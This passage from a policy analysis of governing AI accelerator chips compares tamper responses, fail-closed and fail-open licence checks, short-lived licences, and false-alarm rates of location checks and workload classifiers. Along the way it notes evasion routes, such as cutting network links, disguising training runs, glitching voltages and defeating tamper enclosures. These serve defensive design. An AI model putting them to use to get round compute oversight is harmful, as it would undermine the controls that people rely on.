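Suppose a technician at the cloud company near the border opens an enclosure to replace a failed part, and the sensors register this as an attack. The company's loss depends on what the chip destroys in response, although people often call any chip that reacts "self-destructing".

The mildest response is to erase the keys that protect data or model weights. Anything the chip encrypted with them becomes unreadable, but the company can load another copy if it has one. In a training run, the company would lose the work since the last saved version of the model. The chip is unharmed, although someone should inspect it before it handles secrets again.

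Erasing the key that proves the chip's identity has a more lasting effect. The chip can still compute, but it can't sign an attestation, so it would fail its next location check, and customers who require attestation would have to use another chip. If the design allows it, the maker might be able to inspect the chip, install a new key and register it. Keys the maker fuses into the chip at manufacture, as Nvidia does in the H100, are harder to replace. Erasing such a key means burning the remaining fuses until the old value is gone. ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up* describes how the company added erasure to this kind of memory.

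Erasing the identity key would not deter a smuggler who only wants computing power, because the chip would keep running. It would stop the smuggler from using a stolen key to answer location checks from another device. Even Petrie's embedded lock would still accept licences, because it checks them with a public key.

A designer could close this gap by encrypting something the chip needs, such as its firmware, so that the chip cannot start once the key is erased. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would hold against a sophisticated attacker. One rogue employee at the chipmaker could leak an unencrypted copy that would work on every chip. Alternatively, the authoriser could renew licences only for chips that can attest. A chip that had erased its key would then lock when its current licence ran out, unless the intruder had already disabled the lock.

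Blowing fuses or antifuses in the computing circuits disables the company's chip, which is worth about $37,500 at the price the Russian buyers paid. Writes to one-time-programmable memory are irreversible, according to OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, so the maker could only replace the chip. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with specialised equipment could repair antifuses quickly enough to restore many chips.

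| What the chip destroys | What the owner loses | Can the chip still compute? | Could the maker restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys that protect data or weights | Any data without another copy | Yes | No need, though someone should inspect it |
| Key that proves its identity | Attestation, and any service that requires it | Yes, unless it needs the key to start | Only if the design accepts a new key |
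| Its computing circuits | The chip | No | No |

### Working examples in other devices

The US government's standard for devices that store and use secret keys is FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Since 21 September 2026, certificates under the previous version have counted only as historical, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*

The physical requirements of FIPS 140-3 distinguish tamper evidence from tamper response, much as FlexHEG does. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for customers who want to certify products, summarises the standard's four levels. Level 1 requires only production-quality parts. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and materials that hide the module's workings. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that detects tampering at its removable covers and doors, and the module should immediately erase its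 unprotected secrets when this happens. Level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure, and requires the module to stay secure outside its normal operating conditions.

AMD describes a response that erases secrets but does not destroy the hardware, so a certified module could in principle be useful again with new keys. A governed chip would need to do more than erase secrets, because its computing power is valuable even without them.

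In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found four devices with a level 4 certificate, made by IBM and Private Machines. All four are cryptographic coprocessors, not AI accelerators. An enclosure for Nvidia's B200 accelerator would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal foam that blocks any straight path inside. Liquid cooling needs either pipes through the wall or a heat exchanger in it. An accelerator's many fast connections to other chips also have to pass through the wall.

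Microchip's programmable PolarFire chips come closer to permanent disablement. Microchip's *Zeroization* describes two erasure modes. "Like New" destroys the customer's data and keys but lets the customer program the chip again. "Non Recoverable" also destroys the factory's keys and data and the certificate that identifies the device. The chip's only remaining function is then to give its owner a signed record of the erasure.

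Cutting the power does not save the data on a PolarFire chip, because the chip sets a marker before it starts erasing and resumes erasing if it finds the marker at the next start. An accelerator could probably use the same method without much trouble. Permanent disablement is harder to copy, because PolarFire is a programmable chip that does nothing useful until somebody loads a design into it, while an accelerator's arithmetic circuits are fixed at manufacture. Erasing keys disables those circuits only if the maker has made them depend on the keys.

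Researchers at the University of Vermont and the chipmaker Marvell have built a circuit that physically destroys its own key. Harper, in *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*, reports that the circuit contains a PUF and two ways to damage the PUF. One raises the voltage to push metal atoms out of place until the wires break. The other puts 2.5 volts across transistors meant for less than 1 volt, which quickly breaks down their insulation. The team demonstrated the circuit on a 3-nanometre test chip, so it should be possible to make it on the same production lines as advanced processors.

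The raised voltage goes to the lines that hold the key, so the rest of a larger chip could keep computing unless it needed that key. The trigger needs more work. Eric Hunt-Schroeder, who led the project, and his colleague Tian Xia told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that tampering with the metal case could set off the circuit. They had applied for a patent but did not know when or how the circuit would reach the market. Marvell's *Self destructing encryption keys and static and dynamic entropy in one chip* (2024) presents the circuit as technology for aerospace and defence, along with a separate design that can cancel a PUF's old key and create a new one. The second design might suit honest owners better, because a chip could get a new identity after a false alarm.

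The only physical tests on a data-centre AI chip used explosives. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported eight tests with small charges on Nvidia's P100, a much older chip than the H100. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose and three had little or no clear effect. The speaker argued that physical destruction is more certain than erasing keys, but these results suggest that its reliability depends heavily on the set-up. The tests did not include a tamper sensor. A product would need permits, safety training and approval for shipping, and someone would have to dispose of unexploded chips. Petrie and colleagues prefer methods that add no serious new safety hazard, which seems a good reason to rule out explosives in ordinary data centres.

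### What could set off the response by mistake?

Repairs are the most predictable cause. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. That makes at most about 360 faults. If every chip had its own enclosure and each fault affected one chip, about 2% of the enclosures would have contained a fault during the run. With 72 chips in each enclosure, as in one of Nvidia's current racks, the average enclosure would have contained more than one fault.

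Many faults need only a restart, but given these numbers, the size of the enclosure matters. With one accelerator per enclosure, an operator can replace the whole unit without opening it. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but they would need spare chips inside so that operators could leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne also suggest supervised repair procedures, which would have to prevent an owner from passing off tampering as maintenance.

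In the 2024 design, the tamper response starts if the sensors lose both external and battery power, since otherwise an intruder could wait for the battery to run out. A chip left too long in transit or storage would therefore destroy itself before anyone had used it. Putting the battery outside the enclosure would make it easier to replace, but someone would still have to remember to do so.

AI chips get hot enough to affect the calibration of the tamper sensors. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a chip giving off 700 watts would be 42°C hotter than the outside of a copper enclosure 2 centimetres thick. The difference shrinks when the chip is idle, so the sensors would have to tolerate large temperature swings every time a job starts or stops. They would also have to tolerate a cooling failure, or a move from a cold aircraft into a warm building. Making the sensors less sensitive would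 help in all these cases, but it would also make a careful intrusion harder to detect.

No manufacturer or researcher seems to have published a false-trigger rate for a tamper-responding enclosure. FlexHEG's designers list a tolerable rate as a requirement, and the 2024 paper adds that the rate will depend on calibration and needs thorough testing. A FIPS certificate doesn't provide this rate because it covers how well a module protects its secrets, and a module that erased its keys once a month without cause could still protect them perfectly.

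If a false trigger destroys the chip, an operator might tolerate one enclosure in a thousand triggering by mistake each year, but probably not one in a hundred. At the lower rate, an operator with 100,000 separately enclosed chips would lose 100 of them a year, or about two a week. At $37,500 each, that comes to $3.75 million a year, or 0.1% of what the chips cost. At the higher rate, false triggers would destroy nearly 5% of the chips in five years. Petrie and Aarne guess that an added cost of 1% to 2% would typically count as a significant burden. If the response erased only data keys, the operator might accept even the higher rate, since each mistake would mean repeating some work instead of losing a chip.

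This average assumes that accidents happen separately. Someone who could trigger the sensors remotely could destroy all the chips in a data centre at once, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody can set off the response at scale.

### What happens to the evidence?

Destroying a chip can also destroy the evidence of why it was destroyed. Investigators would want to know what the sensors measured, which firmware the chip was running and what work it had done. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor that checks the rules to store months of logs. If the chip encrypted those logs with a key that it then erased, nobody could read them, and a government that had tried to break the rules could blame a faulty battery. An honest operator whose battery really was faulty would also have trouble proving it.

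Microchip's signed record solves part of this problem. It contains the device's serial number, a summary of the erased memory and a number supplied by the user, which lets the user check that the record is new. It proves that the chip erased its data, but not why. A governed chip could also sign its last sensor readings, or regularly send copies of its logs outside the enclosure. Signing during an attack would take time and keep the key in use for longer, so sending copies in advance seems safer.

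### Making break-ins expensive

The strongest reason to accept these drawbacks is that destruction makes failed attacks expensive. An attacker can keep working on a chip that only records break-ins until an attempt succeeds, but loses the chip after one failure if it destroys itself. An attacker who succeeds one time in five needs 5,000 chips to free 1,000 of them, at a cost of about $188 million.

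The benefit shrinks as attackers become more capable. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though they did not know the cost per device. Someone has already broken an older IBM coprocessor. If an attacker can disable the sensors before they react, the chip never destroys itself, but false triggers still destroy honest owners' chips.

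Under export controls, a smuggler in a country that inspectors cannot enter has little to fear from a broken seal, so by Petrie and Aarne's reasoning only a tamper response would work. But a chipmaker can't tell in advance which chips will be smuggled, so it would have to put the same mechanism in every customer's chips. Those chips could then destroy themselves by mistake, and nobody has published how often that would happen. Until someone measures that rate on accelerators in normal use, a safer design could automatically erase only the data keys and let an inspector, where one can reach the chip, decide what to do with the chip itself.

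## Should a chip stop or keep running when a check cannot be completed?

A tamper sensor gives the chip a reading to act on, but in other failures the chip receives nothing. If a digger cut the fibre cable to the cloud company near the border, neither location challenges nor licence renewals would reach its chips. A fail-closed chip would stop, and a fail-open chip would keep running. The designer has to choose between them in advance, because nobody can send new instructions to a disconnected chip.

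### The case for stopping

An authoriser can't rely on sending an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, because the owner may already have taken it off the internet. Petrie made his embedded lock a dead man's switch for this reason.

A check that fails open has the same weakness. If a chip keeps running whenever a challenge or a renewal fails to arrive, its owner can escape the penalty by unplugging a cable or blocking an address in a firewall, which takes far less skill and equipment than copying the chip's private key. The rule would stop only chips whose owners stay connected, and most of those owners have no violation to conceal.

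Under a fail-closed rule, the owner gains nothing by cutting the connection, and the authoriser can stop a chip without finding it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that if a surprise inspection shows that chips are missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them.

### Web browsers chose to keep going

Browser makers faced the same choice. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. If someone may have stolen the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For years, the main browsers checked for revocation by querying the authority, and if no answer came, they accepted the certificate anyway. Engineers call this soft-fail and the alternative, rejecting the certificate, hard-fail.

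Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, wrote a small program to test the policy. It let a browser's ordinary traffic through but returned an error to every revocation query. He reported the results in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari loaded pages with no sign of a problem. Chrome 12 showed a warning that Langley suspected many people would ignore.

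To use a stolen certificate, a thief has to intercept the victim's traffic, for example through a fake Wi-Fi network, and can then usually block the revocation query too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

A fail-open chip would be in an even worse position, because its owner can always cut the connection. But ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) argues that soft-fail is still useful for signed programs, because someone who emails a malicious program usually can't block the recipient's revocation query. Similarly, a customer who rents chips for a forbidden purpose usually can't cut the data centre's link to the authoriser. A fail-open check could therefore stop a dishonest customer of an honest cloud company, but not a dishonest owner.

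Browser makers had good reasons to accept the weakness. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found that about 15% of the queries timed out. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often blocked them until the guest had logged in, although the login page itself needed a certificate. Langley also warned that if every browser used hard-fail, attackers could take down many websites by flooding one authority's servers, and he wasn't sure that the authorities could afford to defend their servers. *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for reforming web certificates, also says that hard-fail needs redundant servers that are almost always available.

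### The case for carrying on

An authoriser that licensed a million fail-closed chips would be just as tempting a target. A flood of traffic could block its renewals, a bug could corrupt its list of approved owners, or a fire could destroy its signing keys. Any of these could stop lawful work in every data centre that relied on it. An attacker could therefore damage a country's AI industry without breaking into any of those data centres.

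Such a failure can spread widely without an attacker. On 6 December 2018, mobile networks in several countries broke down. Ericsson's initial analysis, in *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), traced the main problem to an expired certificate in two versions of the software for its SGSN–MME, a machine in the core of a mobile network. The company said that most of the affected networks had recovered the same day.

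SoftBank's *Apology for mobile communication service troubles* (2018) reported that software in all the company's Ericsson packet-switching machines malfunctioned at 1:39 pm, and that customers across Japan had no 4G service until 6:04 pm. In Britain, the outage affected O2 and three other brands that use its network. O2 said Ericsson had told it that operators in 11 countries had the same trouble, according to *Ericsson software glitch hits mobile services in Britain and Japan*.

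SoftBank's machines were in two centres, Tokyo and Osaka. A second site normally protects a network if the first fails, but the machines at both sites failed together, presumably because their certificates expired at the same moment. An authoriser could reduce this risk by giving chips different expiry times, so that the first few to stop would serve as a warning about the rest.

The outage also supports frequent renewal. When a system that renews licences every day breaks, its operators can find out within a day, but nobody has a reason to look at a multi-year certificate until it expires.

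### Licences that last for days

A chip can also fail closed after a delay. Langley proposed this for the web in 2011. Certificates would be valid for only a few days, and an authority that wanted to revoke one would stop renewing it. If the authority's servers went down for six hours, nobody would notice. Only an outage of several days would cause trouble.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, made short-lived certificates generally available in January 2026. They last 160 hours, a little under a week (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). According to ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, they contain no address for checking whether they have been revoked. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* says that Firefox does not check short-lived certificates for revocation. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*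 says that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, though industry rules will limit all certificates to 47 days from March 2029.

Browser makers also support revocation without live queries. In 2012, Langley announced that Chrome would regularly download a list of important revocations. An attacker would have to block the downloads continuously from the time of the revocation, whereas blocking a live query takes only a moment. Firefox has stored such a list since version 137 and updates it every 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. This works because the browser's user wants the updates. A smuggler would willingly block them for years, so a governed chip has to rely on expiry.

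The length of the licence then determines how much protection each side gets. Suppose each licence lasts *V* days and a chip receives a replacement every *R* days. The chip has *V* days left just after a renewal and *V* − *R* days left just before the next. An outage can start at any time, so every chip can run through an outage of up to *V* − *R* days. But if the authoriser decides to cut off a user just after a renewal, that user can keep running the chip for *V* days.

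| Licence length (*V*) | Renewal (*R*) | Outage that every chip survives | Longest run after a cut-off | Work that 10,000 chips could do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Daily | 6 days | 7 days | 1.7 million chip-hours |
| 30 days | Daily | 29 days | 30 days | 7.2 million chip-hours |
| 30 days | Weekly | 23 days | 30 days | 7.2 million chip-hours |

Renewing more often lengthens the longest outage that every chip can keep running through, but never beyond *V*. So no renewal schedule can guarantee honest users a longer grace period than a user the authoriser has cut off might get.

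Seven-day licences seem the better choice for large clusters. A six-day margin is ample for an outage like SoftBank's, which lasted less than four and a half hours. Thirty-day licences would protect users from a much rarer kind of failure. But they would also let the owner of 10,000 diverted chips do about a third as much work as Meta's 16,000 chips could do in the 54 days of Llama 3 training mentioned earlier. Seven-day licences would reduce that to about 8%.

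The renewal schedule also affects how long an outage a chip can survive. O'Gara and colleagues point out that licences with smaller limits need renewing more often, which has both advantages and drawbacks. Certbot, a program that renews web certificates automatically, waits until half the lifetime has passed if that lifetime is under 10 days, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. A site with a 160-hour certificate can therefore count on surviving an outage of only 80 hours. Daily renewal would raise this to 136 hours.

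The formula assumes that each licence replaces the last, but in Petrie's embedded lock each licence adds to the chip's allowance. If the authoriser sent a seven-day licence every day, the chip would use one day's allowance and save the other six. After a month it would have about 180 days in reserve. To keep the limit at seven days, the authoriser would have to start the chip with a week's allowance and then add only one day's worth each day.

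Even this would limit how much work the chip can do without setting a date by which it must stop. Petrie's allowance counts operations, so a week's allowance could last two weeks on a chip that is busy half the time. An owner who lost authorisation could also save the allowance and use it months later, as long as the chip stayed powered on.

### A power cut can end the grace period

Petrie's embedded lock loses its allowance at every restart, so the *V* − *R* margin exists only while the power stays on. If a chip with six days left loses power for a second, it can't compute until new licences arrive.

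Data centres have batteries and generators for short power cuts, but a storm or an earthquake can knock out the power and the network together. The chips would then lose their grace period when they needed it to keep running without the network.

Ordinary faults would also be harder to recover from. A training run interrupted at the same rate as Meta's Llama 3 run would have about 52 interruptions during a six-day authoriser failure. Any chip that had to be switched off and on again would be unusable until the authoriser recovered, and one missing chip can stall thousands of others. The operator would need spare chips that were already licensed and running.

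Petrie describes a variant in which the block builds its nonce from a fixed identity and a count of the licences it has used, instead of a random number. The block records the count in antifuses, and about 2,000 of them would be enough for daily licences over five years. This variant might help after a power cut, because the next nonce would be predictable and the authoriser could sign a spare licence in advance for the owner to load. Petrie does not propose this use, and the spare would not restart the chip if other blocks still used random numbers. The spare would also give an owner who had lost authorisation extra time to use the chip.

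The firmware lock handles restarts better. A power cut wipes out the rest of the current licence, but not the unused licences in the chip's memory. An owner with seven one-day licences would lose less than a day's permission, while an owner with one seven-day licence could lose nearly all of it. However, each licence may burn a fuse, in which case daily licences would use up 60 spare fuses in two months.

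### When the authoriser fails

Petrie suggests using licences that last for days, and sending nonces and licences by satellite or on storage devices if the network fails. The nonces from 4,096 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take up about 655 megabytes, which is small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

A courier has to take the nonces to the authoriser and bring back the licences. The chips must stay powered on throughout, because a chip that restarts generates a new nonce, which its licence won't match. The timing is easier with the firmware lock, because the authoriser can sign licences as soon as it has the chips' identification numbers, and the courier only needs to travel one way.

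Other delivery routes don't help if the authoriser's own system has failed, and recovery could be slow even after repairs. By Petrie's figures, the authoriser would renew every block twice a day. If it had only enough signing capacity for that, and all the chips had run out of authorisation, restarting the whole fleet would take 12 hours. The authoriser could shorten this with spare capacity, and could restart hospitals' chips first.

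Losing the signing keys would be much worse. Petrie acknowledges that destroying every copy of them would permanently disable chips with his embedded lock, because nobody can change the public key in their circuits. At the Russian buyers' price of $37,500 each, a million chips would be worth $37.5 billion. The firmware lock is safer in this case, because the chipmaker could sign an update containing a new public key.

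Petrie's backup keys, which he would encrypt and guard with strict physical access controls, should make accidental loss very unlikely. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

Dividing the key between several parties makes theft harder but can make loss more likely. If six of nine governments have to sign each licence, the chips can still be licensed after three governments lose their keys, but not after four do. Petrie's separate keys for each batch of chips would limit the damage from loss as well as from theft. His design also allows for more than one public key in the circuit, so a chip could accept licences signed with a second, emergency key that the authoriser kept offline.

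These answers deal well with a broken link and fairly well with a failed server. Permanent loss of the keys is unlikely if the backups are good, but a designer who permanently builds a single key into a million chips relies on those backups for as long as the chips are in use.

### Slowing down when the licence runs out

A chip could also run slowly after its grace period. Al Ramiah and colleagues allow either a shutdown or a severe slowdown when the licensed amount runs out, as the RAND scheme does.

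If a chip slows down instead of stopping, the benefit to an owner who has lost authorisation depends on the reduced speed. Over 180 days, a chip that stopped after a seven-day grace period would do seven days' work. If it instead dropped to 1% of normal speed after the grace period, it would do less than nine days' work, so the authoriser would give up very little by leaving it on. At 20%, it would do nearly 42 days' work.

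Honest users would also notice the difference. Suppose a hospital sends scans to a data centre, where a model takes 30 seconds to analyse each one. At 20% of normal speed, each analysis would take two and a half minutes, which is slow but usable. At 1%, it would take 50 minutes, which could be too late in an emergency.

Those times assume that no queue builds up. When SoftBank's 4G network failed, the surge of traffic onto its older 3G network caused further trouble there. If a hospital normally keeps its chips busy, a queue would build up at 20%, because scans would arrive faster than the chips could process them. The hospital would have to reserve the chips for urgent cases.

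### Hospitals, power grids and isolated sites

The authoriser could also give hospitals longer licences. The work that diverted chips can do before they stop depends on how many there are and how long their licences last. Eight chips with one-year licences could do about 70,000 chip-hours of work, or 4% of what 10,000 chips could do in a week. Long licences for small users would therefore add little risk, provided a smuggler couldn't collect thousands of chips by posing as hundreds of hospitals.

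The problem is harder for a grid operator that uses AI chips to plan how to restore electricity after a blackout. With Petrie's embedded lock, the chips would restart with no allowance, and they might be unable to get a licence because the blackout had also shut down the network. The operator would then have to restore power to the network before it could use the chips. Longer licences would not help, since the restart would erase them. The chips would have to start at reduced speed without a licence or accept a spare licence from storage. Otherwise, the operator would be wise to keep some ordinary computers for the job.

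Neither rule works well for isolated data centres, because their chips can never answer a location challenge over the internet. A fail-closed location check would make isolation impossible, even for developers who use it to protect their models from theft. A fail-open check would let any smuggler avoid the test by claiming to run an isolated site.

Licences suit these sites better because someone can bring them in on a storage device. With 30-day licences and a weekly delivery, the chips would keep running through three missed deliveries in a row. The firmware lock would be easier to use here than the embedded lock, whose nonces have to leave the building at every renewal.

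## How often would legitimate users be hit?

Long licences and exceptions for hospitals reduce the harm when an honest user's check fails. How much of this protection users need depends on how often such failures happen. Nobody has measured their rate for a governed chip, because nobody has built a complete one. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary computers, tests on existing AI chips and simulations.

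### Error rates measured so far

*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) describes a location check that uses three servers surrounding the place where a computer claims to be. The servers time messages that pass through the computer and use the delays to decide whether it is inside the triangle they form. In a test with 77 computers in North America and 34 triangles, the method wrongly rejected 2.0% of true location claims and wrongly accepted 1.0% of false ones.

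Those figures exclude computers close to a triangle's edge. In the largest triangles, with sides of roughly 1,000 kilometres, the excluded zone extended about 100 kilometres from the edge, so a data centre 80 kilometres from a border might not have been counted. But data centres have steadier connections than most computers. False rejects rose to 4% when the researchers added simulated Wi-Fi delays, which suggests that a good wired connection helps. IAPS rates timed replies from AI chips as highly effective but gives no error rate for them.

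Workload classification means estimating what a chip is doing. If an agreement forbade large training runs, an authoriser could use classification to decide whose licences to renew. In April 2026 Ansari reported that classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, in data centres where nobody was trying to hide the training. Ansari found no systematic tests of classifiers against deliberate evasion and no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Three papers have since begun to address these gaps.

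Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, to classify work as training or not. In their baseline test on nine chip models, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. Across 20 families of methods for disguising training, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. A new chip model poses a greater risk to honest users. A classifier trained on one data-centre model and tested on another stayed above 90% accuracy, but could still make several times the usual number of errors.

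Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then added a rule to catch one way of disguising a workload, and tuned it to cause no new false alarms on the recordings used for tuning. On recordings kept out of the tuning, the rule raised the false-alarm rate of one version of the detector by 0.6 percentage points and of another by 2.5 points. Error rates that a developer measures on its own tuning data are likely to be too low in the same way.

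The third paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), gives false-alarm figures for a meter on a data centre's electricity supply, but only from simulated data. The researchers set their detector to give a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 windows, so a verifier who acted on every alarm would wrongly flag an honest data centre about three times a day. When they combined the windows into a running score, the detector gave a false alarm on only three of 2,000 simulated days of honest operation.

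Nobody seems to have published an error rate for licence checks on AI chips. The cryptography should almost never reject a valid licence. Mistakes are more likely to come from a late form, an outdated list of approved owners or a faulty server, and those depend on how well the authoriser runs its system.

### Why a third of the flagged chips could be innocent

A test that is right 99% of the time can still flag many legitimate users when most users are legitimate. For example, if smugglers have diverted 2% of a million chips, a test that catches 95% of the diverted chips will flag 19,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000 chips, it adds 9,800 false flags, so about a third of the flagged chips belong to legitimate users.

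The table varies two of these assumptions. The 2% error rate is the false-reject rate that Abdou and van Oorschot measured, and the test still catches 95% of diverted chips.

| Chips diverted | Honest chips wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 2% | 2% | 19,000 | 19,600 | 51% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |
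| 0.2% | 2% | 1,900 | 19,960 | 91% |

The better export controls work, the less a flag means. If smugglers divert fewer chips, true flags become rarer but false ones do not.

The same arithmetic applies to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. In their test, 97% of the work it labelled as training was training, but training made up a large share of the test workload. If only 2% of the jobs in a data centre were training, about 40% of the classifier's flags would be correct.

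In the first case, an alert-only rule would lead to 9,800 needless enquiries, while a lockout would stop 9,800 honest chips.

### Daily checks and large clusters

Those figures are for a single round of checks, but a governed chip might be checked daily. If a legitimate user's chip has a 0.01% chance of a false lock each day, its chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 3.6%. In a fleet of a million such chips, 100 would lock by mistake on an average day.

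At that rate, someone with eight chips would see a false lock about once every three and a half years. The operator of a large training run would see them far more often, and one missing chip can stop all the others. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 gives a baseline for ordinary faults. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts that at one unexpected interruption every three hours on 16,384 H100s.

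A run of that size and length uses about 885,000 chip-days. The next table shows what three illustrative error rates would add to the run, assuming false locks occur independently.

| False locks per chip per day | Honest chips hit at least once in a year | False locks expected in the run | Compared with 419 unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 8,847 | 21 times as many |
| 0.01% | 3.6% | 88 | 21% as many |
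| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.04% | 0.9 | 0.2% as many |

At one false lock per million chip-days, the run has about a 59% chance of at least one, but the operator would hardly notice it among 419 other interruptions. A rate of 0.01% per chip-day would be more of a nuisance, and 1% would stop the run every nine minutes.

Smaller clusters also have frequent faults. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips. False locks at a rate of one per million chip-days would interrupt a job of that size about once every two years and eight months.

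A verifier who monitors whole data centres has the same problem with repeated checks. Kimpson and colleagues designed their running score so that the chance of a false alarm should stay below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. But months of innocent readings would lower the score so much that a training run started later could take a long time to raise it again. The verifier would probably have to reset the score regularly. If it were reset every day, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, about 31% of honest data centres would trigger at least one false alarm a year.

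### Ten thousand blocks that all have to work

The many security blocks that make Petrie's embedded lock hard to defeat could also make it less reliable for an honest owner. Petrie says that if any local part of the chip is broken, the whole computation will be faulty, so a single block that stops by mistake could make the chip's results wrong.

If each block has a small chance *p* of wrongly stopping on a given day, the chance that at least one of a chip's 10,000 independent blocks does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10,000*p*. To keep false locks down to one per million chip-days, each block could wrongly stop only once in 10 billion days, or about 27 million years. Even if each block wrongly stopped only once in a million days, about 1% of chips would stop every day.

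Simple circuits can be extremely reliable, and the factory could test for blocks that are faulty from the start. But the required failure rate is so low that engineers would need to test a very large number of blocks to confirm it. A designer could also let the chip work around a few dead blocks. Tolerating ten failures among 10,000 blocks would give an attacker little help, provided that nobody could run useful work through those ten alone. Working around a dead block would be easier if it controlled one of many identical arithmetic units than if it directed data around the chip.

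Petrie also suggests adding circuits that detect voltage glitches, which attackers can use to make a chip skip a security check. A block that detected a glitch would reset its allowance to zero. An ordinary disturbance in the power supply might then lock many blocks at once. The multiplication above would no longer describe the risk, because it is valid only if blocks fail independently.

### When a second check repeats the first one's mistake

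A chip can reduce false locks by locking only after several failed checks in a row. If each check has a 1% chance of failing by mistake and the errors are independent, three in a row will all fail by mistake one time in a million.

Real errors often have lasting causes. Suppose that one mistaken failure in a hundred comes from a fault that lasts through the next two checks. Three failures in a row would then occur about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the simple calculation predicts.

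Abdou and van Oorschot's results suggest that the benefit of repeating a measurement can run out quickly. Their method takes a majority vote over many rounds of measurement. It wrongly rejected 4.1% of the computers with 10 rounds and 2.0% with 100, and increasing the number to 600 brought no further improvement. If the errors had been independent, a vote over 100 rounds should have removed nearly all of them. The computers that were still wrongly rejected probably had some lasting feature, such as an indirect network route, that caused errors every time.

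This also means the same honest users may be hit repeatedly. Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for a regular rhythm in power use, because a training run alternates between computing and exchanging data about once a second. They warn that some permitted work, such as running a finished model on a large batch of stored questions, could have a similar rhythm. A company that does this every day might trigger the detector every day, however many windows the verifier combines. The verifier could keep a list of known harmless patterns for each site, but an operator who knew the list could make training look like one of them.

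Repeating a check or renewal request helps least when one fault affects everyone. A bug in a firmware update will produce the same wrong result each time on every chip that installs the update. If the authoriser's servers wrongly refuse renewals for a day, a chip that requests renewal every hour will get 24 refusals, but the later ones add no evidence against its owner.

### The Windows validation failure of August 2007

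At about 3:30 pm Pacific time on Friday 24 August 2007, the servers for Windows Genuine Advantage, Microsoft's system for checking Windows licences, began rejecting valid copies of Windows. The fault lasted until about 11:15 the next morning and affected fewer than 12,000 computers worldwide, according to Microsoft's *update on validation issues*.

Microsoft's *So what happened?* attributes the failure to human error. Someone accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers before they had received a related change to the encryption of product keys, so the servers declined valid requests. Microsoft removed the code within half an hour, which fixed activation (the check on a newly installed copy), but later validation checks kept failing. The company had expected the removal to fix both and lacked the monitoring to see that it hadn't.

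Microsoft designed the system to fail open, so every copy of Windows would have passed if the servers had been down. But the servers were running and returning wrong results, so the rule did not protect anyone. One reader of the company's blog asked why Microsoft had not disconnected the servers while it repaired them, which would have let every copy pass. That is a sensible emergency measure for a fail-open system, but it would not help chips that need a new licence to keep running.

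The penalty was fairly mild. Affected computers lost some visual effects, a memory feature, optional updates and part of their protection against spyware, but they kept working and still received security updates. Each user had to validate the computer again on a Microsoft website to restore everything.

Even so, the false result harmed people in ways that restoring the features could not undo. A software developer in Germany commented that he had accused his son and a friend of his daughter's of stealing his licence key, and that both were still angry with him. *Microsoft Fixes Validation Issue that Withheld Vista Features* (Galli, 2007) quotes another commenter, who noted that pirated copies with the check disabled had worked normally all weekend. A faulty licence server would likewise not affect a smuggler who had disabled the lock on a governed chip.

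Petrie's locks would have one advantage in a 20-hour fault like this, because a grace period of several days would outlast it unless the chip lost its allowance in a restart. A chip designed to obey an explicit order to stop would not have that protection.

### Getting a wrongly locked chip back to work

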